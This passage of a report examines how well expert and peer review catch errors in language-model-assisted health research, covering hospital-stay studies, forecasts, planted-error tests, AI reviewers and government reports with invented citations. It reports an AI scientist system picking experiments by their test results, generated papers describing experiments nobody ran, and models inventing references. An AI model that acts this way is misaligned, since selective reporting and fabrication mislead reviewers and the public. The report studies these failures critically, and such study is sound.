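|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays assigned for review | 52 | 44 |
| Expert ratings | 287 | 290 |
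| Model and expert within one point | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| Model and expert exactly equal | 32.1% | 28.3% |
| Within one point expected by chance | 63% | 58% |
| Within one point if every factor scored 4 | 76% | 76% |

Rating every factor a 4 would have almost matched the model on long stays and beaten it on readmissions. The published figures of over 70% therefore mostly reflect the wide margin and the experts' tendency to give middling or high ratings.

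The model's confidence scores were somewhat informative about how experts would rate its proposals. For long stays, the experts' average rating rose from 2.3 for the factors the model was least confident in to 4.0 for those it was most confident in. For readmissions, it rose from 2.6 to about 3.6, with no difference between the two highest confidence groups. A team could reasonably use such scores to decide which proposals to read first, but not which ones are right.

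### Agreement with experts who disagree

Vossler and colleagues also compared the model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. They used only the factors that every reviewer had rated, 18 for long stays and 20 for readmissions, each set from four patients.

| Ratings within one point | Long stays | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Model and expert | 77.8% | 65.0% |
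| Difference (95% CI) | 5.2 points (−6.9 to 16.1) | −7.5 points (−19.0 to 3.0) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few factors, this is weak evidence that the model did as well as an expert. On readmissions, the model's agreement could plausibly be 19 points lower than an expert's.

The experts' agreement with each other was also a low standard for judging the model. Two experts gave a factor exactly the same score only 31.5% of the time for long stays and 23.0% for readmissions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for long stays and 0.16 for readmissions. A model can match this level of agreement even if neither it nor the experts have identified the real causes.

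The experts' ratings weren't fully independent either, because they had all read the same model-written case for each factor. Anchoring may have pulled them towards the model and each other, as it did with the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels. This would raise the figures in both rows of the comparison, but we can't tell by how much because the study had no group that worked without the model's text.

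Each evaluation took 10–12 person-hours, or a little over two minutes per rating. That is enough time to read an argument for a proposed cause and check a quotation or two, but not to read the chart, since the typical long stay in the evaluation had 72 notes. The earlier analysis by hand took roughly four hours per patient, though that also included mapping hospital processes with frontline staff.

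### What the ratings leave out

Vossler and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of relevant factors that the model identifies. They encouraged reviewers to comment on factors the model had missed, but none did, which the researchers attribute to limited resources. The lack of comments provides very little evidence about recall, because the reviewers had not gone through the charts independently.

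The team then ran the system on 500 hospital stays for each question, which took about 30 minutes. It grouped the proposed factors into 27 themes for long stays and 22 for readmissions. These covered all the categories the hospital had found by hand (six for long stays and three for readmissions) and added six new themes for long stays and seven for readmissions.

Finding the old categories again was an easy test, so it does not make up for the missing measure of recall. The team's first prompt, written with little clinical input and run on the smaller GPT-5 Mini, produced factors covering 26 of the 27 final themes for long stays. Categories such as discharge planning are so broad that almost any reading of hospital charts would turn up examples.

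The order of the themes changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order). Some of this change may come from the different patients in each run, but it still matters because a hospital would choose its projects from this ranking. The researchers ran the final model only once per chart, so nobody knows how much the ranking would change on a second run.

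Vossler and colleagues also tested no causal claims, and expert ratings could not have shown whether a lack of early follow-up helps explain readmission. The model found this lack in 448 of 484 readmissions, or 93%. If about 93% of the patients who were not readmitted had also lacked early follow-up, it would do little to explain who was readmitted. The study could not make this comparison because all the charts belonged to readmitted patients, and an expert who rates one patient at a time can't make it either.

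The hospital plans to test remedies based on the findings. Those trials will provide the first real evidence of whether the experts rated the right factors highly.

### Rationales for epidemic forecasts

Like a hypothesis, a forecast is unproven when an expert reviews it, although later data will show whether it was right. Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, asked 12 public health practitioners to judge forecasts of influenza hospitalisations in 30 past situations. The researchers chose periods when late reports had distorted the figures, such as around holidays.

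The practitioners saw forecasts from three systems. Two gave only numbers, while the third, which used Qwen 2.5 7B, also gave a two-sentence rationale. One rationale was that a recent fall probably reflected disrupted reporting and that the real trend was still upward. The practitioners gave the third system an average of 4.25 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.60 and 2.35 for the others. Their ratings of its clarity and their confidence in acting on its forecasts were similarly high.

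The rationale may well have helped, since readers need to know why a forecast contradicts the latest figures. But the practitioners never rated the same system without its rationale, and that system also made more accurate forecasts than the other two. Hu and colleagues hid the systems' names, but the practitioners must still have been able to see which one wrote explanations. The ratings therefore don't show how much of the system's rating was due to the rationale and how much to the quality of its forecasts.

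They also can't show whether practitioners would notice a bad rationale, because the researchers describe no deliberately wrong ones. The system's own errors could have served the same purpose. In a separate test on incomplete early data, about 31% of the surges the system predicted did not happen, and it missed 28% of the surges that did. A rationale that attributes a fall in admissions to late reports would sound just as reasonable when the fall is real. Comparing practitioners' trust in correct and incorrect forecasts would show whether the rationales helped them tell the two apart.

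### Hypotheses from faulty chains of papers

Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, came closer to testing experts on bad material. They trained a small model based on Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) to read a chain of medical abstracts, each meant to build on the one before, and propose a hypothesis with a rationale. In some chains, they replaced papers with irrelevant ones so that the papers no longer built on one another.

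Ten experts, including four doctors, reviewed the model's output from 15 chains, with at least three experts for each. Five chains were valid and ten were deliberately faulty. These were the average ratings out of 5:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Does the rationale follow from the model's analysis of the papers? | 3.47 |
| Does the research idea follow from the rationale? | 3.90 |
| Is the hypothesis clear? | 3.88 |
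| Is it original compared with the papers in the chain? | 3.21 |
| Is it feasible to test? | 4.22 |
| Would it have an impact? | 3.69 |

Two thirds of the output came from broken chains, so these ratings look surprisingly good. But the averages combine valid, obviously broken and subtly broken chains, so they can't show whether experts gave lower ratings when the chain was broken. The model may also produce a correct rationale from a broken chain by ignoring the irrelevant papers. The researchers did not write wrong rationales to test whether the experts would catch them.

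The labels for which papers were relevant to earlier ones are uncertain. They came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and matched experts' judgements only about 63% of the time in a sample of 50.

In one example from a faulty chain, the model proposed that a probiotic would reduce respiratory infections in people with Crohn's disease. An expert rated it 5 for feasibility and 3 for clarity, originality and impact, and one expert comment was that the idea mixed two different diseases. The experts could see weaknesses in a proposal, but a false hypothesis could still do well on three of the questions they answered. A high feasibility rating means only that researchers could run the study, and two of the other questions concern whether one piece of the model's text follows from another.

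For a different hypothesis, about nurses and community health workers treating diabetes, an expert found a 2024 study with similar aims that the model had not seen. Vasu and colleagues take this as evidence that the hypothesis is feasible and relevant. The match suggests that the model can propose questions researchers want to study, but one favourable example doesn't establish how often its answers are right.

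### Whether ratings predict results

The best test of expert ratings is to carry out the ideas and see whether the highly rated ones succeed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, though in language technology rather than health. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them ideas written by human experts or by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

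Experts first read only the proposals and rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones. After the proposed work was done, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas no longer scored higher, and the human ideas ranked above them on many measures.

The experts seem to have overrated the model's ideas in particular, because scores for the two kinds of idea changed by different amounts. Noise in the first ratings should have changed both by similar amounts. A likely reason is that models are good at writing proposals that sound new and well thought out, while many practical problems appear only when someone tries the idea.

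The final scores were still expert opinions, although the experts now had results to judge. The study was small, and the model is long out of date. For health research, the study probably matters more for showing the need for this kind of follow-up than for the size of the drop. A project in language technology can take a few weeks, while a trial of a new discharge procedure may take a year, so a hospital team that relies on ratings would wait much longer to learn that the ratings were wrong.

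### Checking predictions against survey data

Some hypotheses can be checked much sooner because the relevant data already exist. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues used a US health survey of 80,000 adults from 1999 to 2018 to calculate 115,056 associations between exposures, such as chemicals and diet, and characteristics of the people surveyed. They then asked a model to predict the direction and strength of a sample of 1,500 associations. In the abstract, they identify the model as ChatGPT-4o in one place and as a version of o1 in another.

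A third of the associations in the sample passed a very strict statistical test, a third passed only a looser one, and the rest were not statistically significant. The model also rated the evidence for each pair as high, trending or borderline.

| Pairs | Predicted direction matched the survey | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence rated high by the model | 73% | 0.49 |
| Passed the strict test | 65% | 0.25 |
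| Passed only the looser test | 43% | 0.09 |
| Borderline | 12% | about 0 |

The model did best on established associations, some of which it may have learned from papers based on the same public survey. It did little better than chance on weaker associations, which are probably more like the new hypotheses researchers want from a model. It also predicted the strength of associations poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

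The 73% in the table represents only about 17 correct predictions, because the model rated the evidence as high for just 23 pairs. The 12% for borderline pairs is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two directions, which suggests that many predictions gave no direction and counted as misses. The 12% also can't cover all 1,233 pairs that the model called borderline, because the total number of matches would then be too low to fit the other rows. It may refer to the pairs that were not significant in the survey.

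Even so, the result of this check could contradict both the model and the experts, unlike the expert ratings in San Francisco. Patel and colleagues also could not verify 41% of the references the model cited, so a reviewer who judged its explanations only by how scientific they sounded would have relied on many doubtful sources.

An association in a survey doesn't prove that one thing causes another, but a hypothesis that predicts the opposite association needs a good explanation. The San Francisco team could similarly compare patients who waited for a cardiologist with similar patients who did not. If those who waited went home just as early, the proposed cause would look doubtful, even if the experts had rated it highly.

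### Errors in the question

A model can also reason correctly and describe the data accurately while answering the wrong question. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied one form of this error in child welfare, health care and employment. They asked models to write code that predicts risk and checked whether the code predicted the outcome the decision required.

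In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. But workers did investigate many of the children in the records, and those children's families may then have received help.

Suppose the records contain 100 children with similar circumstances. Workers investigated 80, of whom 8 were reported again within six months. They did not investigate the other 20, of whom 8 were reported again. A program trained on all 100 would learn a risk of 16%, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without an investigation is 40%. The program would rate these children as fairly safe because investigations had protected most of them, and a worker who trusted it might decide not to investigate the next such child.

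In the notation that Zhang and Coston use, X is the information about a child, T is 1 if workers investigated and 0 if they did not, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome that would follow without an investigation. The program learned the average of Y given X, but the workers needed the average of Y(0) given X. One remedy is to train only on the children whom nobody investigated:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

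This works only if X includes everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the child's risk, and if workers left some children of every kind uninvestigated. If they investigated the children who sounded most at risk on the phone, and nobody recorded why, the remaining children would be safer than average and 40% would be too low.

Zhang and Coston tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These are the shares of responses whose code predicted the right outcome:

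| | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| September models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| August models, plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| September models, plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models rarely failed once the prompt described the situation in ordinary language. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the method, both sets succeeded at least 99% of the time. The models therefore had more trouble working out what the user needed than carrying out the technical work. The researchers suspect that the higher scores on employment reflect a famous dataset that was probably in the models' training data.

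Written explanations were quite useful here. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses (86 of 150) mentioned the problem but did not fix it. Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the code did not predict what would happen without an investigation. A reviewer who knew which risk the workers needed to predict could have caught the error from that warning, but would have missed it by checking only whether the explanation matched the code, because the explanation was accurate.

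The explanations were less helpful about assumptions. When the prompt was to train only on people who had not received the intervention, just 2.4% of the August models' correct programs and 21.1% of the September models' came with any statement of the assumptions behind the method. For the rest, a reviewer would have had to know the assumptions already.

The study has limits as a guide to real projects. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses, although one of the researchers checked a sample and closely agreed with its scores. Nobody ran the code, and the child-welfare records were synthetic. The tests also covered only one kind of badly chosen question, and the researchers had decided in advance what the right question was. On a real project, experts may disagree mainly about what the right question is.

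Experts may also adopt a model's choice of question without noticing. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which researchers gave model assistants arbitrary preferences about how to analyse data. Expert analysts who used the assistants followed these preferences in 86% of choices, and in 92% when choosing the outcome to measure. Some analysts would have made the same choices anyway, but the figures are a reason for experts to write down the quantity they want before they see the model's analysis.

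While developing its system, the San Francisco team first asked which factors lengthened a patient's stay. The experts judged each delay separately and did not work out how several delays combined, so the team changed the rating question to whether fixing the factor would "streamline patient flow". This change brought the model into closer agreement with the experts, and the new question may suit a hospital that wants to remove delays.

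A real delay doesn't always lengthen a hospital stay. If a patient spent all week waiting for a nursing-home bed, a late heart scan may not have added a day. The final prompt still asked for factors that had added at least 12 hours, but the statement that experts rated didn't include that requirement. They could correctly give the late scan a 5, so a manager would be mistaken to read the resulting ranking as a list of the causes of long stays. The prompt also told the model to leave out full nursing homes and refused insurance, because the hospital can't change them directly. If those were the main reasons patients stayed too long, the experts would not have seen them among the factors they rated.

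## What review has missed in manuscripts and published reports

If a team's own experts miss an error, a journal's peer reviewers are usually the next people who could catch it. They have less to work with than the team's experts, because they get the manuscript and perhaps some supplementary files, but hardly ever the 10,000 death reports or the labels a model gave those reports.

### How many planted errors peer reviewers find

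In the best-known test of ordinary peer review, which predates language models, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) reports that 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives separate results for the three papers, each reviewed by between 418 and 522 people. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.05 major errors and 0.85 to 1.09 minor errors, depending on the paper.

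The reviewers detected about 29–34% of major errors and 17–22% of minor ones. Some of them received training in peer review, but the training made no significant difference. Del Mar and Hoffmann describe the results of other attempts to improve peer review as mixed.

The rates probably understate reviewers' ability to find errors. Some reviewers recommended rejection before they had listed every error, which is sensible when a paper has two fatal flaws. Others may not have known much about randomised trials. All the reviewers were in the UK.

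Journals normally send a manuscript to more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each caught 29% of the major errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 64% and miss about three of the nine. Real panels probably do worse, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to spot.

Ordinary peer review misses about two thirds of major errors, so it would be unfair to dismiss expert review of model output because it also misses many. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages to patients missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. The similarity between the two figures means little, because the errors, the material and the time available were all different.

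The *BMJ* result is also a reason not to rely on peer review to catch errors that expert review misses. In the earlier example, an expert who read 1,000 labelled records left 41 of them wrong. A peer reviewer can't find any of those 41 because the manuscript reports only totals, though she can ask how the team measured the errors.

### Auditing the paper or the whole record

An audit of research by "AI scientist" systems gives some evidence of how much is missing from a manuscript. These systems plan an experiment, run it and write the paper with little or no human help. The audit was 53.7% accurate from the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with the records of the work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah reported these figures in *PNAS* in 2026, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*

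In the preprint of *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than human experts to do the auditing. Its accuracy in that version rose from 51.4% to 74.0%.

They looked for four flaws in papers from two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. The model saw either the paper or the paper with the code and the logs of everything the system had done. These are the shares of projects that it flagged:

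| Flaw | Paper alone: flawed projects | Paper alone: sound projects | Full record: flawed projects | Full record: sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into the training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting misleading measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the run with the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
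| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones, so its verdicts were close to guesses. With the full record, it did much better but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, the model would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, and someone would have to review all 348.

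Of the flaws in the table, health and social researchers are most likely to share the last. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments at a time and recorded which it chose to develop or report. When they reversed the test results so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, the system picked that candidate 49% of the time. Before the change, it had never done so. The finished paper would describe only the chosen experiment and look normal, as would a paper by a researcher who had chosen among prompts by their test results.

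The audit was artificial in some ways. The model was told which flaw to look for and worked from written rules for spotting it. Where a flaw was rare or absent, the researchers inserted it by hand, changing the code and, for leaked test data, the logs to match. These inserted flaws may have been easier to find in the full record than natural ones. All the projects were in machine learning, and no human audited them under the two conditions.

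Human reviewers, like Gemini, can't see discarded runs that a manuscript doesn't mention. They would surely do better than Gemini on some of these papers, but the gap between the two conditions comes mostly from what material the auditor was given, and that part of the result seems likely to hold for experts too.

### AI systems as error finders

If peer reviewers miss so many errors, a journal or research team might ask a model to check first. To test how well this works, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Between March and June 2026, he ran the papers through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

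GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3 the fewest, 30. Combining all the systems raised the total to 93, but running the same model three times turned up nothing new.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the best. The test also contained other omissions, because Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy and he made it harder partly by deleting text.

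Lay readers of model reasoning also had trouble noticing missing steps. A reporting checklist could help because it lists what should be there. Del Mar and Hoffmann recommend CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, and cite a trial in which an extra review based on reporting guidelines may have improved papers slightly.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is hard to judge how useful GPT-5.5's 71 detections are. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find those errors, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems in his results made 3,641 comments in total. Many must be duplicates, and some of the rest may be correct, since the original papers also had flaws. But an editor who wanted to find all 93 errors would have had to sort through roughly 360 comments per paper.

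The scoring is also uncertain because a language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. He had developed the errors with Claude's help and did not check all 100 by hand. He also doesn't know how common each kind of error is in real papers, so 71% is not an estimate of the share of real errors that GPT-5.5 would catch.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had each AI system review clean copies as well. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, which is encouraging, but the count covered only clear claims of error, not vaguer complaints. AI models and automatic checks, not people, decided which claims were false.

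The choice of model had the largest effect on how many errors were found. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. A statement that a paper was checked with AI could therefore refer to a fairly thorough check or almost none.

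Misreported citations were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues created them by changing what the papers said about earlier work, in the worst cases reversing its conclusion. The team's own system, Skepthical, found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical was the only one that always retrieved and read the cited papers, which plausibly explains its lead, although its developers are not ideal judges of it. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have already learned the literature.

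AI reviewers can also approve fabricated research. Liu and colleagues describe a study called BadScientist, in which programs wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run. The AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The papers were built to deceive, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about how AI reviewers treat honest manuscripts. But the study shows that an overall score can be unreliable even when the reviewer's comments contain a warning.

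### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

Counting the planted errors a reviewer catches doesn't measure whether the reviewer's other comments are any good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Fourteen of the papers were in the health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

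GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated reviewer did, but their correct criticisms were more often important and were better supported.

Part of this lead may come from the format. Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five criticisms, each with quotations as evidence, while the human reviews contained an average of 8.8 points in any form. One of the researchers' examples of a human "criticism" is a question about a possible further use of the method. If the human reviewers had picked their five best points and added quotations, they would probably have scored higher.

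About a quarter of the models' points were ones no human had raised. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so three AI reviews give an editor less variety than three human ones. This doesn't contradict Litvak, whose systems caught more together than any one did alone, because models can miss many of the same things and still differ on others.

The scientists also described 16 weaknesses typical of the models but not of people. Three of them explained most of the incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's customary methods, losing track of material spread over several long files, and exaggerating small faults. A team that used a model to check its coding could soon run into the first, since a codebook is a set of customs that an outsider would not guess. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones.

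The study can't give a detection rate for any reviewer, because nobody knew all the faults in the 82 papers. A fault that every human and AI reviewer overlooked doesn't appear in the data.

### Three public reports

Reviewers of some government reports have missed much simpler errors. In May 2025, the White House released an assessment of children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, chaired the commission, and several other cabinet secretaries sat on it. Within days, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies cited in the assessment did not appear to exist. The assessment named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as the author of one of them, but she said she had not written it.

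Officials called the problems formatting errors, corrected the references and said the substance of the report had not changed. They did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The *Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to its citations. This is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT or a related tool to collect references, but it doesn't show whether a model wrote any of the text, or who failed to check it.

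AI use is better established in the Australian case. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job-search appointments. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One of the invented works was a book attributed to a professor at his own university, on a subject outside her field.

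Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version in October 2025 that its team had used GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood. Deloitte did not publicly say that the model had invented the references, although this is by far the most likely explanation.

The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada, had also hired Deloitte to write a plan for its health workforce. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million, and the government released it in May 2025. That November, *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of its citations were false. Deloitte said it stood by its recommendations and had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of the research citations. The firm thus acknowledged using AI for some citations, but outsiders can't tell whether a model produced each of the false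 ones.

A false reference is about the easiest commission error to catch, because anyone can search for the title in a minute, without medical training. These references most likely survived because nobody who approved the reports looked them up. If so, the cases provide little evidence of how well experts detect errors when they check the source. They do show that a named firm or a cabinet secretary can take responsibility for a document, much as journal rules require of authors, without anyone having looked up its references.

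### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Nobody knows how many reports were prepared with AI or what share of those contain serious errors, so a failure rate can't be calculated. Organisations often don't say whether they used AI, and no journalist or academic checks the references in most reports.

If outsiders check the references in one of every 50 AI-assisted reports, three discoveries would suggest about 150 faulty reports in all. If they check nearly every report, those three might be nearly all there are. The news coverage would look the same in both cases.

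These cases were also unusually likely to be discovered. All three reports dealt with contested policies, and at least two had cost a lot of public money, so critics had reasons to read them closely. Outsiders could also prove the errors without access to any records. If a model had mislabelled 300 interviews or left the most important study out of a review, there would have been no false citation to find. A list of scandals therefore overrepresents false citations and contains almost no omissions or coding errors.

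The cases also don't show that AI has made published work worse. Errors were common before language models. Houghton cites a count of 314 articles with published corrections in five leading medical journals over 12 months. To show a change, someone would need to check random samples of reports from before and after 2023 in the same way.

### How health researchers run their evaluations

Reviews of published studies give a more systematic picture than scandals do, because they can count how researchers set up their expert evaluations. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies and proposes a set of evaluation principles called QUEST. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies published up to July 2025.

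Most evaluations used very few people. These totals combine the clinical and public-health studies that Yang and colleagues counted separately:

| Evaluators per study | Studies |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22 (31%) |
| 3–5 | 25 (35%) |
| 6 or more | 21 (30%) |
| Not clearly reported | 3 (4%) |

The evaluators were usually qualified. In 51 of the 71 studies, they were all clinicians from a single specialty. Such a panel has relevant expertise, but its members may all share the same habits. Yang and colleagues also found clinicians rating how well patients would understand an answer, though patients would have been better judges of that.

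In the earlier review, studies of clinical decision support, where errors can do the most harm, used a median of two evaluators and 22 model outputs. Even if the evaluators found no errors in 22 randomly chosen outputs, the model's true error rate could be as high as about 13%. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified evaluators are scarce and expensive.

They also counted how many studies blinded their evaluators, meaning that the evaluators did not know whether a text came from a model or a person. Only 41 studies (29%) said they had, 20 (14%) said they had not, and 80 (56%) gave no information. In some of those 80, the evaluators probably judged only model output, so there was nothing to conceal.

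Blinding of this kind removes prejudice for or against machines, but it doesn't make a review independent. A study could truthfully call its experts blinded even if they all started from the model's text.

Few studies seem to have reported how well their evaluators agreed. Among the 142 studies, Tam and colleagues list five that used Cohen's kappa and three that used the intraclass correlation, a similar measure for numerical ratings. Their list covers only the 11 most common statistical methods, so it leaves out rarer measures and simple percentages. Seventeen studies used a t-test, typically to compare the model's average score with a human one. Such a comparison is hard to interpret without knowing whether two evaluators would score an answer the same way.

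Yang and colleagues give no counts for blinding or agreement, so it is unclear from the two reviews whether practice improved after 2024. They report that the limitation researchers mentioned most often in their own studies was the subjectivity of human evaluation. Five of the 71 studies did not define the qualities that their evaluators rated.

In about half of the studies (37), evaluators rated whether the model's answers were complete. A specialist can often judge this for a question such as how to treat a common infection, because she already knows what a full answer contains, but she cannot judge whether a list of circumstances taken from a death report is complete unless she has read the report.

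Both reviews mostly cover models that answered medical questions, advised clinicians or taught patients and students. Neither was designed to describe how researchers check coded records, extracted data or hypotheses, and those checks may be better or worse.
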